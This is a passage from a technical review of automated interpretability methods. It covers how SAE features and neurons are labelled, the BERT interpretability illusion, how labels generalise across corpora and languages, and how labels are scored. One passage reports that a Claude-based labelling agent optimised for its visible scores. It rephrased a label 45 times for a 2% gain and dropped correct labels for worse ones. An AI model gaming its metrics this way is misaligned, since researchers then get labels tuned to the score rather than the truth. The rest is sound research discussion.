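SAEExplainer did best on all three layers, but on the Llama model its lead over Claude was less than three points. The choice between ordinary explainers often made a bigger difference. Paulo and colleagues had found hardly any difference between Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human labeller, though they used different features and scores. Writing text from a label may be a better way to tell a good explainer from a mediocre one, since a vague label gives the writer little guidance.

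He and colleagues also describe two labels that their method corrected. Neuronpedia had labelled one feature of Gemma 2 9B as coding syntax and elements of web development, but a text written to fit that label, about a button in an HTML template, did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer's label names the programming language Dart, its core library and several related terms. A text written from this label reached an activation of 135.54, above the feature's recorded maximum of 80.59.

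The other is a feature of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5 had labelled it as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence about an analyst who "checks" figures and "signs" a report scored zero. According to SAEExplainer, the feature responds to film titles containing the word "Hates". A sentence with three invented titles, including "The Dog Hates Mondays", reached 12.44, compared with a recorded maximum of 2.97.

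The zeros are good evidence that the old labels were too broad, but it is less clear that the new ones are exactly right. "Hates" is a third-person verb ending in "-s", so GPT-5's label may well have fitted the contexts it came from. The successful sentence combines the word with film titles, so we can't tell from it whether the titles matter. "She hates the rain" would be a simple test. The Dart sentence likewise mentions the core library, a file, a class and two programming concepts, any of which might have caused the activation.

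The way He and colleagues choose the preferred labels encourages this kind of detail. One strongly activating text is enough for a high score, and a label is not penalized for leaving out other text that activates the feature, so a label that describes only part of a feature can beat one that describes all of it. When He and colleagues increased the number of candidates from two to ten, more of the generated sentences activated the feature, but the labels became worse at describing its effect on the output. They suggest that choosing labels for their activation scores narrows the labels' meaning.

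Specific labels make it easier to tell features apart. He and colleagues compared 2,000 features in pairs and selected the 10% of pairs whose directions were least similar. Of these, 15.9% had default Neuronpedia labels that ranked among the most similar 10% of all pairs, compared with 3.7% for SAEExplainer's labels. The figure would be 10% if label similarity were unrelated to direction similarity, so the default labels did worse than chance.

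*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of input but relies only on existing labels, without feedback from activations. Meng, Guo and colleagues had a language model filter Neuronpedia's labels for quality and trained Gemma 3 27B on up to 48,000 of them, changing only the layers after the point where the direction enters. Another language model judged whether Gemma's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's on features left out of training. The labels agreed for 52.3% of features that met the same quality standard as the training data. Under a stricter standard, agreement was 56.1% for features from the whole SAE and 80.5% for those with low numbers, which training prioritises in this type of SAE. Before training, Gemma's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for less than 3% of features in each group.

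Meng and colleagues point out that agreement with Neuronpedia doesn't prove that a label is correct. A label can also differ from Neuronpedia's without being wrong. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and SAEVerbalizer's is "forever". The token with the strongest activation in the top contexts is consistently "forever", so SAEVerbalizer's label seems better.

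The main advantage of Meng and colleagues' explainer is that, once trained, it can label a new feature with one short prompt and no search through a corpus. It could also label features of a smaller SAE on the same layer without further training, and its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 56% to 66% of them.

A decoder direction is incomplete evidence about when a feature fires, because that depends on the encoder row and the bias. The explainer would get identical input for two features with the same decoder column but different biases, even though one might fire at every mention of a subject and the other only at the clearest mentions. Both methods also depend indirectly on contexts, because the labels in their training data came from activating text.

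### Agents that test their own labels

An agent extends Bills and colleagues' revision step by letting the language model choose its own experiments. Parkhamchuk and Payne gave Claude Haiku 4.5 tools to fetch contexts from any part of the activation range, look up the words the feature promotes, steer the model under study and score a label. The most useful tool measured the feature's activation on new sentences, so the agent could test sentences that should activate the feature, sentences that shouldn't, pairs that differed only in the suspected trigger, and edge cases meant to prove the label wrong.

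The word "video" looked like a plausible trigger for one feature. The agent wrote sentences about music videos as a negative test and concluded that the feature responds to recorded evidence, not to videos in general. For another feature, the single-step label named the preposition "on", but the agent correctly found that the feature responds to nouns related to television. In *NeuronScope* (2026), agents handle polysemantic neurons by drafting broad labels and then splitting them into separate meanings.

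Despite these successes, the agent's labels did not score better overall than labels written in a single step. On the 27 features that the experts had also labelled, the agent's labels averaged 81.6% over detection, fuzzing and embedding, compared with 83.8% for the single-step labels and 67.6% for the experts' labels.

The experts' result probably reflects the scoring more than the labels. Their label for "so far", "thus far" and "to date" scored 59% on detection, while "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. Any context that contains "so far" fits both labels, so a scorer that applied the longer label correctly would do worse with it only on non-activating text that contains "thus far" or "to date". Such text is rare, so the longer label should have scored almost as high. Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the qualifications in careful labels cause the scorer to make mistakes. They also regard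 the scores as weak evidence that many SAE features have no clean description.

The agent could see its scores while it worked, and it learned to optimise for them. In one run it rephrased a label 45 times for a 2% improvement without investigating the feature any further. In several others it found a correct label, kept refining it and ended with a worse one. Steering could have revealed features that are better explained by their output, but the agent rarely used it because labels about output did not raise its scores.

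Labelling each feature with an agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70. At Paulo and colleagues' estimated price for single-step labelling, $0.39 would buy almost 2,000 labels. For now, agents make most sense for features that somebody already has a reason to investigate.

### Agents on ordinary neurons

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report much better results with agents, though on different units and tests. Working at Goodfire, an interpretability company, they studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model. They argue that neurons are easier to describe than the move to SAEs suggests, if one focuses on strong activations. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than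 the rest.

Agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers then tested. A language model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. The researchers also switched off a neuron and substituted activations that a model had predicted from the neuron's description. For strong activations, this recovered 73% of the restorable damage. Text written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

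The figure of 95% needs careful interpretation, because a label can be much too broad and still score well against random text. Neuronpedia's unsuccessful label for the Dart feature, "coding syntax", is an example. Suppose a test contains 100 passages about Dart that activate the feature and 100 random passages that don't, five of which contain other code. A scorer using this label would accept all the Dart passages and correctly reject 95 of the random ones, for an accuracy of 97.5%. But the label would wrongly predict that the feature activates on code in other languages, which is nearly all code. To reveal this error, the test would need hard negatives, which are non-activating examples chosen because they resemble the activating ones, such as passages of Python or JavaScript.

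The 73% comes from a more demanding test, since the model has to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token, but it applies only to strong activations. The generated text shows that a description captures at least one thing that activates the neuron very strongly, but not that it captures everything that activates it. For example, Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second role connected with tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado might still produce text with a record activation.

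The blogger testingthewaters (2026) replies in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* by asking which prompts the neurons were studied on. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour nobody has seen yet, and a description that works on familiar text may not help with that.

### Describing one activation at a time

Natural language autoencoders explain a model's activations without a fixed list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the model's entire internal state at one token in one layer and describes it in words. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. They train the two copies together to make the reconstruction accurate.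 In the versions they evaluated, the reconstructions explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The output is a few short paragraphs about one position in one text, whereas an SAE label should hold wherever its feature fires. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of its internal state at the end of this line already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written the rhyme. The researchers edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and adjusting related words, and rebuilt the internal state from both versions. When they steered the model with the difference between the two states, the rhyme changed about half the time.

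This method needs no top-activating contexts, and it can describe things that an SAE has no feature for. But its descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer might name a king whom the text never mentions. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for repeated themes and trust single details less.

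## When the pattern changes with the data

An explainer usually works from contexts in only one corpus, so its label may describe a pattern in that corpus rather than the feature. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the same neurons on several corpora and often found a different pattern in each.

### One neuron, three patterns

BERT, an older language model from Google, can turn a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each position in this list as a neuron, then looked for the sentences that gave a neuron its highest values.

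In Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meanings of songs, such as "What is the meaning behind the song 'Angel' by Eric Clapton?" In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described events on particular dates, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In online novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and bags, including a business card, a walkie-talkie and a document from a briefcase. Each list would have supported a confident label, but none of the three labels would fit the other two lists.

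To find out how common this is, the researchers collected 624,712 sentences from four corpora: the Quora questions, the novels and two sets of Wikipedia text. They listed the ten strongest sentences for each of several randomly chosen neurons and random directions. A random direction is a set of 768 random numbers, and a sentence's value along it is the sum of the sentence's own numbers, each multiplied by the random number in the same position. Training gives the model no reason to represent anything in particular along a direction chosen at random afterwards.

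Two annotators then looked for a pattern in each list. Some lists contained ten sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which corpus each list came from, but not whether the list was a random draw.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron (25 lists) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Strongest along a random direction (33 lists) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
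| Random draw (29 lists) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The sentences with the strongest activations have more in common than random ones. Where annotators found a pattern, it covered about seven of the ten strongest sentences, compared with five of ten random ones. But neurons did no better than random directions, so a clear pattern in the top contexts is poor evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit of the model.

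The researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, but this figure is rough. The counts for the separate corpora add up to the same totals of 25 and 33, so each list apparently came from a single corpus. If so, the annotators read at most five neurons on all four corpora.

### Where the patterns come from

One neuron can produce several convincing patterns. Suppose, for example, that a model represents each sentence with two numbers instead of 768, and that sentences on the same subject get nearly the same numbers.

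| Corpus | Subject | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Songs | 6 | 8 |
| Questions | Programming | 3 | 9 |
| Encyclopedia | Dated events | 5 | 1 |
| Encyclopedia | Geography | 2 | 3 |

If the neuron is the first number, the sentences that activate it most strongly are about songs in one corpus and dated events in the other. An arbitrary direction, such as twice the second number minus the first, gives programming and geography instead. Some group of sentences always lies furthest along a direction, and its members lie close together, so they fill the whole list. The reader then sees a pattern such as songs, even though songs may have no special connection with the first number.

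The example relies on two assumptions, and Bolukbasi and colleagues tested both on BERT. One is that each corpus occupies its own region of the space. They found that a simple linear classifier could use a sentence's numbers to identify its corpus with high accuracy.

The other assumption is that similar sentences lie close together and that this closeness produces the patterns. The researchers compared the distances among a list's ten sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours in the corpus. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement between the two sets of distances was 0.026 for lists with a pattern and 0.010 for lists without one. They conclude that the patterns come mainly from local similarity. The difference is statistically clear, but both values are so low that it seems safer to say only that local similarity contributes to the patterns.

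The same unusual sentences also appear in many neurons' top-ten lists. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of questions furthest from the others filled 48% of all places in those lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the strongest activators for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 1%, or even 10%.

Merging the corpora might not have helped. In the example, a merged list for the first number would contain only songs, because songs reach 6 and dated events reach 5. In BERT, the value ranges of two corpora's top ten sentences overlapped in 38% of comparisons. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one corpus had higher values than any from the other, so a merged top ten would have come entirely from one corpus.

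Some directions in BERT keep their meaning across corpora. The researchers sorted the sentences of each corpus into five groups by a neuron's value and counted how often common words appeared in each group. In any single corpus, about a quarter of the neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall across the five groups, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% did so in all four corpora, but that is still far more than chance would produce. Top-ten lists are a poor way to find these directions because the sentences with the highest values usually have other things in common too.

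A third cause is that people are quick to see patterns. One of the six annotators reported 23 patterns in 40 lists, while another reported 40 in 25. The results for random draws suggest how often a person working alone would be misled. In about a third of their individual judgements, the two annotators found a pattern in sentences that had been put together by chance.

Language models may have the same weakness. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models and groups of 100 people the same psychological tests. In one test, 26 statements described members of one community and 13 described members of another, with the same ratio of good to bad behaviour. Most models still chose a teammate from the community with more statements significantly more often than chance. People had a weaker preference that did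 not clearly differ from chance.

Mai and colleagues did not test feature labelling, where researchers explicitly ask a model what a set of excerpts has in common. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that, in a closely related task, a model can give a fluent name to a group of texts that share words but no recognisable concept, and a second model that sees the same evidence may find the name coherent. Researchers could measure this tendency by including random sets of excerpts among those the explainer labels, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with their annotators.

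### Are SAE features better?

SAE features should help here because, unlike BERT's neurons, they can stay at zero. A neuron in BERT has some value for every sentence, so it has a top ten even in a corpus that contains nothing relevant. In the two-number example, a feature that reads the first number with a bias of −5.5 would fire on songs but on nothing in the encyclopedia, so it would not produce a misleading list of dated events.

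SAE features also fire on individual tokens, so a label has to account for particular words, whereas BERT's 768 numbers represent a whole sentence.

Researchers also now tend to use broader corpora. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied neurons that promote a particular next word, using prompts from the Pile, which combines code, books, academic writing and other sources. Each set of top prompts they counted came from at least two of these sources, most often three to five. They argue that a pattern is more meaningful when it holds across such varied text, but concede that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its highest values in only one kind of text.

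Direct comparisons with neurons also favour SAE features. Bricken and colleagues had one team member rate features and neurons without knowing which was which, using examples from the whole activation range. The median score was 12 for features, where the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable, and 0 for neurons, meaning that the annotator could not form a hypothesis. Using automated scoring, Templeton and colleagues also found that randomly chosen features were easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. Bricken and colleagues also found a counterpart to their Arabic-script feature in a second model with a different random starting point. The two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91, which would be hard to explain if the feature were an arbitrary direction.

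However, none of these comparisons changed the corpus, so they show that a feature has a clearer pattern on familiar data but not whether the pattern holds on other data. Even a clear pattern may reveal little about what the model has learned, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar label scores for trained and randomised models.

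Studies that did change the data are less encouraging. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features of Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered. The features' performance on other datasets varied. Classifiers trained directly on the model's activations did better on the dataset they were trained on, but their results also varied widely on new ones, so sparse autoencoders are not the only source of the problem.

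*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap with other ways of simplifying a model, such as grouping its internal states into clusters. The simplified versions matched the original model more closely on familiar kinds of data than on new ones.

One obvious way to vary the data is to change its language. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critique of Anthropic's work on SAEs, notes that the company reports many features responding to the same concept in different languages and even in images. It raises the possibility that automatic labels hide how much activations depend on context.

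### The same sentence in another language

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A program can convert text from one alphabet to the other letter by letter, which changes the script but keeps the language, wording and meaning the same.

The test used 300 sentences from news, instructional and travel texts. Each had one English version, one Russian version and two Serbian ones, one in each script. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased the English sentences and translated the paraphrases, and native speakers checked and corrected the results. Karne also paired each sentence with an unrelated one of similar length.

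The main model was Gemma 3 27B, with SAEs of 16,384 features. Karne first checked whether features follow meaning. Of the features active on either an English sentence or its Russian paraphrase, an average of 39% were active on both, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences and 73% for the same sentence in the two Serbian scripts. A good part of what the features represent therefore stays the same when the language changes.

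To test the labels, Karne selected features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose Neuronpedia labels described content rather than, say, spelling or punctuation. Such a label implies that the feature should also fire on other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often features with labels written by Claude Sonnet did not.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
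|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, features missed Serbian sentences about four times as often as English paraphrases. They also missed Serbian in Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as the same text in Latin script. The ratio was nearly the same with labels by Gemini. The gap between English and Serbian also appeared in two smaller Gemma models. In the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, features at the deepest layer tested missed 5.9% of English paraphrases and 53.8% of Serbian sentences.

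Karne notes that the order of the miss rates matches how common each form probably is in training data. Russian makes up about 6% to 7% of web pages and Serbian less than 0.3%, and more Serbian text online is in Latin script than in Cyrillic. These differences in frequency could plausibly explain the miss rates, but the study did not test this.

The selection of features exaggerates the contrast between English and Serbian. Every selected feature had already fired on the English original and the Russian paraphrase, which partly explains the low miss rates on rewordings of these texts. The comparison of the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because neither was used in the selection.

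Karne also counted a feature as firing only if it was active on the last token of a sentence. A feature for athletes might fire on "skier" but not on the last token, which would count as a miss. Word order differs between languages, so this could also affect the comparison between English and Serbian.

A hand check of 60 Serbian misses is the most informative part of the study. In 92% of them, the label at least partly fitted the feature's top contexts, which were the evidence for the label. But the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences.

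In the other 42%, the label gave no reason to expect the feature to fire in any language, yet it fired on the English and Russian versions. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, except in Serbian Cyrillic. Its label evidently leaves out something that activates the feature.

The misses therefore combine two errors. When a feature for diseases does not fire on a Serbian sentence about diseases, the label has lower precision in Serbian than in English. The label also has imperfect recall, even in English, when the feature fires on text without the labelled concept. If the 58% figure applies to layer 53, the feature failed to fire on a Cyrillic sentence that fitted its label in about 20% of all cases, rather than 34.6%. A similar correction may apply to the English misses, which Karne did not check by hand. Only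 one person judged the 60 cases, and they could see which script the feature had missed.

### Wrong, or right within limits

A label that fails on a second corpus may still be correct for a limited domain. For example, "diseases" could be accurate for English text but unreliable for Serbian, and adding "in English" would fix the label.

Some researchers want only a local label, one that is accurate for the dataset they are studying. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses SAE features to find differences between groups of texts, such as the answers of participants in an experiment. The explainer reads examples from those texts and writes a label like "discussion of politics", which doesn't need to be accurate for novels or computer code.

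A researcher needs new text from both the original corpus and a second one to tell whether a label is wrong or holds only for the original corpus. Suppose an explainer has read posts from an online forum and labelled a feature "songs". If the feature fires on only 15 of 100 new forum posts about songs, the label was wrong even for the forum, or at least far too broad. If it fires on 90 of those posts but on only 10 of 100 encyclopedia passages about songs, the label is right for the forum but needs a limit.

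The limit may also point to a better label. People on a forum often ask about "the meaning behind" a song, but an encyclopedia rarely uses that phrase. A forum post about "the meaning behind" a painting would test whether the feature responds to the phrase rather than to music.

The second corpus has to contain the concept. If a feature labelled "songs" doesn't activate on text about tax law, we learn nothing new about the label.

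If the feature instead shows a new pattern in the second corpus, the researcher can test each pattern in the other corpus. For neuron 221, the researcher would check its values on song titles in Wikipedia and on dated events on Quora. High values for both would suggest a neuron with two meanings. If neither pattern held outside its own corpus, both labels would probably be side effects of the corpora.

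In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons of a scene classifier twice, once with the annotated images in ADE20k and once with those in Pascal. About half of the neurons received very different labels (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the appendix). Neuron 185, for example, was labelled "chair" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

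They then scored both labels on both collections, with 0.04 as the threshold for a strong response. For neuron 185, "horse" scored 0.153 in Pascal but 0.014 in ADE20k, and "chair" scored 0.077 in ADE20k but 0.011 in Pascal. Of the 69 neurons, only 7 responded strongly to both of their concepts, so having two meanings explains few of the disagreements.

The low scores are not conclusive, though. The measure divides the area where the neuron's response and the concept overlap by the total area that either covers. If a collection has few horses, "horse" will score poorly even for a neuron that responds to every one of them. Counting how many horses activate the neuron would avoid this problem.

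A label can also fit new data. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature of Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to indicate hallucination, meaning statements that a model makes up. The label came from RAGTruth, a dataset for studying such errors. The researchers then found the same pattern in the contexts that activated the feature most strongly in a large collection of chatbot conversations. This is good evidence that the label applies beyond RAGTruth, at least for strong activations.

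Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend labelling with data that resembles the model's training data. This is sensible for the first corpus because it shows what the feature usually responds to. The second corpus should resemble the text for which people will rely on the label. If the feature is meant to detect deception in several languages, that corpus should include deceptive text in each of them, and the researcher should read the results for each language separately so that the strongest English examples don't displace those in other languages.

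## Scoring a label by how well it predicts activations

If a label is right, it should help someone who has never seen the feature predict where it fires. Researchers test this by giving the label to a scorer, usually a second language model, along with texts that the explainer did not see. Using only the label and the texts, the scorer predicts the feature's activations, and the researchers compare its predictions with the real values.

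These scores differ in what the scorer has to predict and which texts it reads. The choice of texts can affect the score more than the wording of the label does. For example, a label that covers five times as many texts as it should can score almost perfectly on one set of texts and no better than chance on another.

### Simulation

OpenAI introduced simulation scoring together with its GPT-4 labels. The scorer predicts how strongly the neuron fires on every token, for example on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

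r = Σ (a_t − ā)(s_t − s̄) / √( Σ (a_t − ā)² · Σ (s_t − s̄)² )

Here a_t is the activation at token t, s_t is the prediction for that token, and ā and s̄ are the averages over all tokens in the test. A token raises r when both values are above their averages or both are below. r is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and close to 0 if the scorer is guessing. The formula divides by the spread of both sets of numbers, so predictions between 0 and 10 can be compared with activations that go up to 80.

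The correlation is a substitute for ablation scoring, a more direct test that takes a lot of compute. Ablation scoring replaces the network's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how much its behaviour changes. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, an overview of the method, OpenAI found the correlation to be a reasonable stand-in. OpenAI also wanted to rule out that labels were predicting activations in ways that only another language model could follow. People preferred the labels with higher scores, which makes this unlikely.

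Simulation needs so many tokens that researchers usually run it on only a few texts per feature, typically a mixture of the strongest contexts and random ones. Paulo and colleagues accept that this saves money but point out that it biases the score towards strong activations. They also question whether predicting exact strengths is the right task for an SAE feature, which is zero almost everywhere. A predictor that gives the feature's average strength wherever the feature fires and zero everywhere else already captures most of the variance. The hard part is predicting where the feature fires, which needs only a yes-or-no answer.

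### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, the scorer gets a label and a few texts and predicts whether the feature activates anywhere in each text. Paulo and colleagues show it five shuffled texts at a time. If the test contains equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, the score can be the share of correct answers. EleutherAI's first version used 50 activating and 20 non-activating texts, so a scorer that always answered yes would have been right 71% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this imbalance and would give that scorer 50%.

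Fuzzing is the same task at the level of tokens. The scorer sees texts in which some tokens are marked and judges whether the marks are in the right place. In an example from the prompt by Paulo and colleagues, the label is about positions in American football, especially the tight end. Marking "tight end" is correct, but marking "about" and "men" in a sentence on offensive line coaches is not.

EleutherAI originally created wrong marks by placing them on random tokens of activating texts. Its scorers mostly failed to reject these marks, which worried the team because random tokens should be easy to rule out. Test items can instead be too easy if they contain shortcuts that let a scorer answer correctly without using the label.

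Some teams replace accuracy with AUROC, which doesn't need a fixed boundary between yes and no. The scorer gives every text a number, such as its confidence that the feature fires. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen activating text gets a higher number than a randomly chosen non-activating one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(number for activating text > number for non-activating text)

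A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) computes detection this way, using a feature's ten strongest contexts and ten random texts. Paulo and colleagues compute it as accuracy, using activating contexts from all ten deciles. Both teams call the result a detection score, but the two numbers are not directly comparable.

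A label can score well on fuzzing but poorly on detection. One feature of Gemma 2 9B activates on "is needed" in "This is needed because Magento" and on "is" in "this is technically correct syntax". Its label describes verbs that connect a subject with further information, usually in formal or descriptive text. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than chance. When the verb was marked, the scorer could match it to the label. Without the marks, it rejected texts that activate the feature and accepted others that don't, including a sentence about a neuroscientist who "calls the research a technologic tour de force". Almost every English text contains a verb that connects its subject with further information, so the label is little help in predicting which texts activate the feature.

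Another feature's label, which describes web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The scorer only had to tell marked links from other marked text in fuzzing, but in simulation it had to work out which parts of each address activate the feature, which the label doesn't specify.

### Surprisal and embedding

Paulo and colleagues also tested two scores that don't require the scorer to answer questions. Surprisal relies on what language models do anyway, which is to assign probabilities to text. A good label should make activating texts less surprising. For a text x and a label z, the benefit of knowing the label is

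log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

where z₀ is a fixed dummy label, "Various unrelated sentences". Suppose a passage about a bank's branches has a log-probability of −66 after the dummy label and −60 after the label "Text related to banking and financial institutions". The benefit is 6. A recipe might be slightly less probable after the banking label, so its benefit would be negative. The surprisal score is the AUROC of these benefits, meaning the chance that an activating text benefits more from the label than a non-activating one.

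The embedding score treats the label as a search query and the texts as documents. A small embedding model turns the label and each text into vectors, and the score is the AUROC of the texts' similarity to the label. Paulo and colleagues used an embedding model with 400 million parameters, and one with 7 billion did not do significantly better.

Embedding scoring is fast, but similarity of subject is a crude guide to what activates a feature. One feature fires on words such as "plus", and its label describes logical operators and conjunctions. The label scored 0.73 on simulation because the scorer correctly picked out "plus" in "plus installation and construction costs". It scored only 0.43 on embedding because a sentence about construction costs has little in common with a description of conjunctions. Another label, about words for direction, movement or progression, scored 0.74 on embedding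 but 0.04 on simulation. Most of the activating texts mentioned motion, but the scorer picked out the wrong tokens.

### Ratings and purity

A scorer can also look at a text and rate how well the label describes it. In its 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The scale had four points:

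- 0: the label is irrelevant to the whole context
- 1: it is related to the context, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text
- 2: it is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the text nearby
- 3: it cleanly identifies the highlighted text

Anthropic then plotted the ratings against activation strength. The plot shows where in the range a label stops being reliable, which can't be seen from a single number. But Claude rated only texts in which the feature fires, so the ratings measure a graded form of label recall and don't test label precision. Anthropic had also picked these four features because they were easy to interpret.

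Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, adapted this kind of rating for a score they call purity. A language model rates natural texts, some with strong activations and some from lower in the range, as 0 if the labelled concept is absent, 1 if it is partly there and 2 if it is clearly there. They discard the texts rated 1, sort the others by activation and compute the average precision:

AP = Σ_j (r_j − r_(j−1)) · p_j

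For each activation threshold j, p_j is the share of texts above the threshold that fit the label, and r_j is the share of all fitting texts that are above the threshold. The score is high if the texts with the highest activations all fit the label.

Purity treats the feature as the detector, so what the formula counts as precision, p_j, is label recall among the texts above the threshold.

Discarding the middle ratings makes the results more stable but leaves out many borderline texts. In a test of different raters, GPT-4o rated about 288,000 texts and gave slightly more of them a 1 than a 2. GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model, agreed with 93% of GPT-4o's 0s and 79% of its 2s, but only 45% of its 1s. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which reports purity alongside EleutherAI's scores, also drops the middle ratings. A label that only partly fits most of its texts could therefore get a purity score based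 on the few clear cases.

### Cost and agreement with people

Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate labels by comparing them with individual contexts and choosing one of four options, from "not related to the text" to a full description of the activating tokens. The raters judged 81 labels on 700 contexts, with at least five contexts per label. The table compares their average ratings with the automated scores using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the labels in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The table also gives the estimated cost of scoring 100,000 features with 100 texts each.

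| Score | Cost with Llama 3.1 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Spearman correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | $31,500 to $219,100 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | not given | not given | 0.34 |
| Embedding | about $50, with an embedding model | | 0.32 |

Simulation costs less when the scorer predicts all activations in a text at once. This method needs the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the tokens of its own prompt, which the companies behind the best closed models don't provide. Researchers who use those models have to pay more to predict activations one token at a time.

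The choice of scorer also affects simulation more than fuzzing or detection. Claude and Llama 70B gave the same labels similar scores on those two methods, but the median simulation score was 0.33 with Claude and 0.29 with Llama. Paulo and colleagues therefore suggest comparing fuzzing by Llama with simulation by Claude. At the token-by-token price, simulation by Claude would cost more than 300 times as much as fuzzing by Llama.

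With 81 labels, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.15, so the order of fuzzing, simulation and detection is uncertain. The gap between these three and the other two is more convincing. It is also unclear how well agreement with the raters measures the quality of a scoring method. The raters chose between options about how well a label describes a given text, so they had no reason to give a label a lower rating if it also described texts on which the feature does not activate.

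Human ratings are expensive as well. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen (2026) budgeted about $2.20 per neuron-label pair for a crowdsourced study of vision neurons. This paid for three raters and 180 images per neuron, but the expected error in the resulting correlation was still 20% to 25%. At that price, 100,000 features would cost $220,000, almost exactly as much as the most expensive form of simulation.

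The automated scores also vary widely in how well they agree with each other. On 800 labels, Paulo and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, which both depend on picking the right tokens, and of 0.79 between embedding and surprisal, which both depend on the text as a whole. The correlation between simulation and surprisal was 0.15. Detection correlated with scores from both groups, at 0.73 with fuzzing and 0.71 with embedding.

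These differences can change the outcome of a comparison. Labels written by a person scored about the same as labels by Claude or Llama 70B on fuzzing and detection, but higher on simulation, with a median of 0.36 compared with 0.30 for Claude's and 0.29 for Llama's. The person was apparently better at describing which tokens activate a feature and how strongly, but the tests based on yes-or-no answers did not show this.

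### One label, several verdicts

EleutherAI's example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" shows how much a label's score depends on the non-activating texts, or negatives. Suppose the label is "the word 'stop'", and 20 of 100 texts containing "stop" activate the feature. The label fits all 20, so its recall is 1. But it also fits the other 80, so its precision is 0.2.

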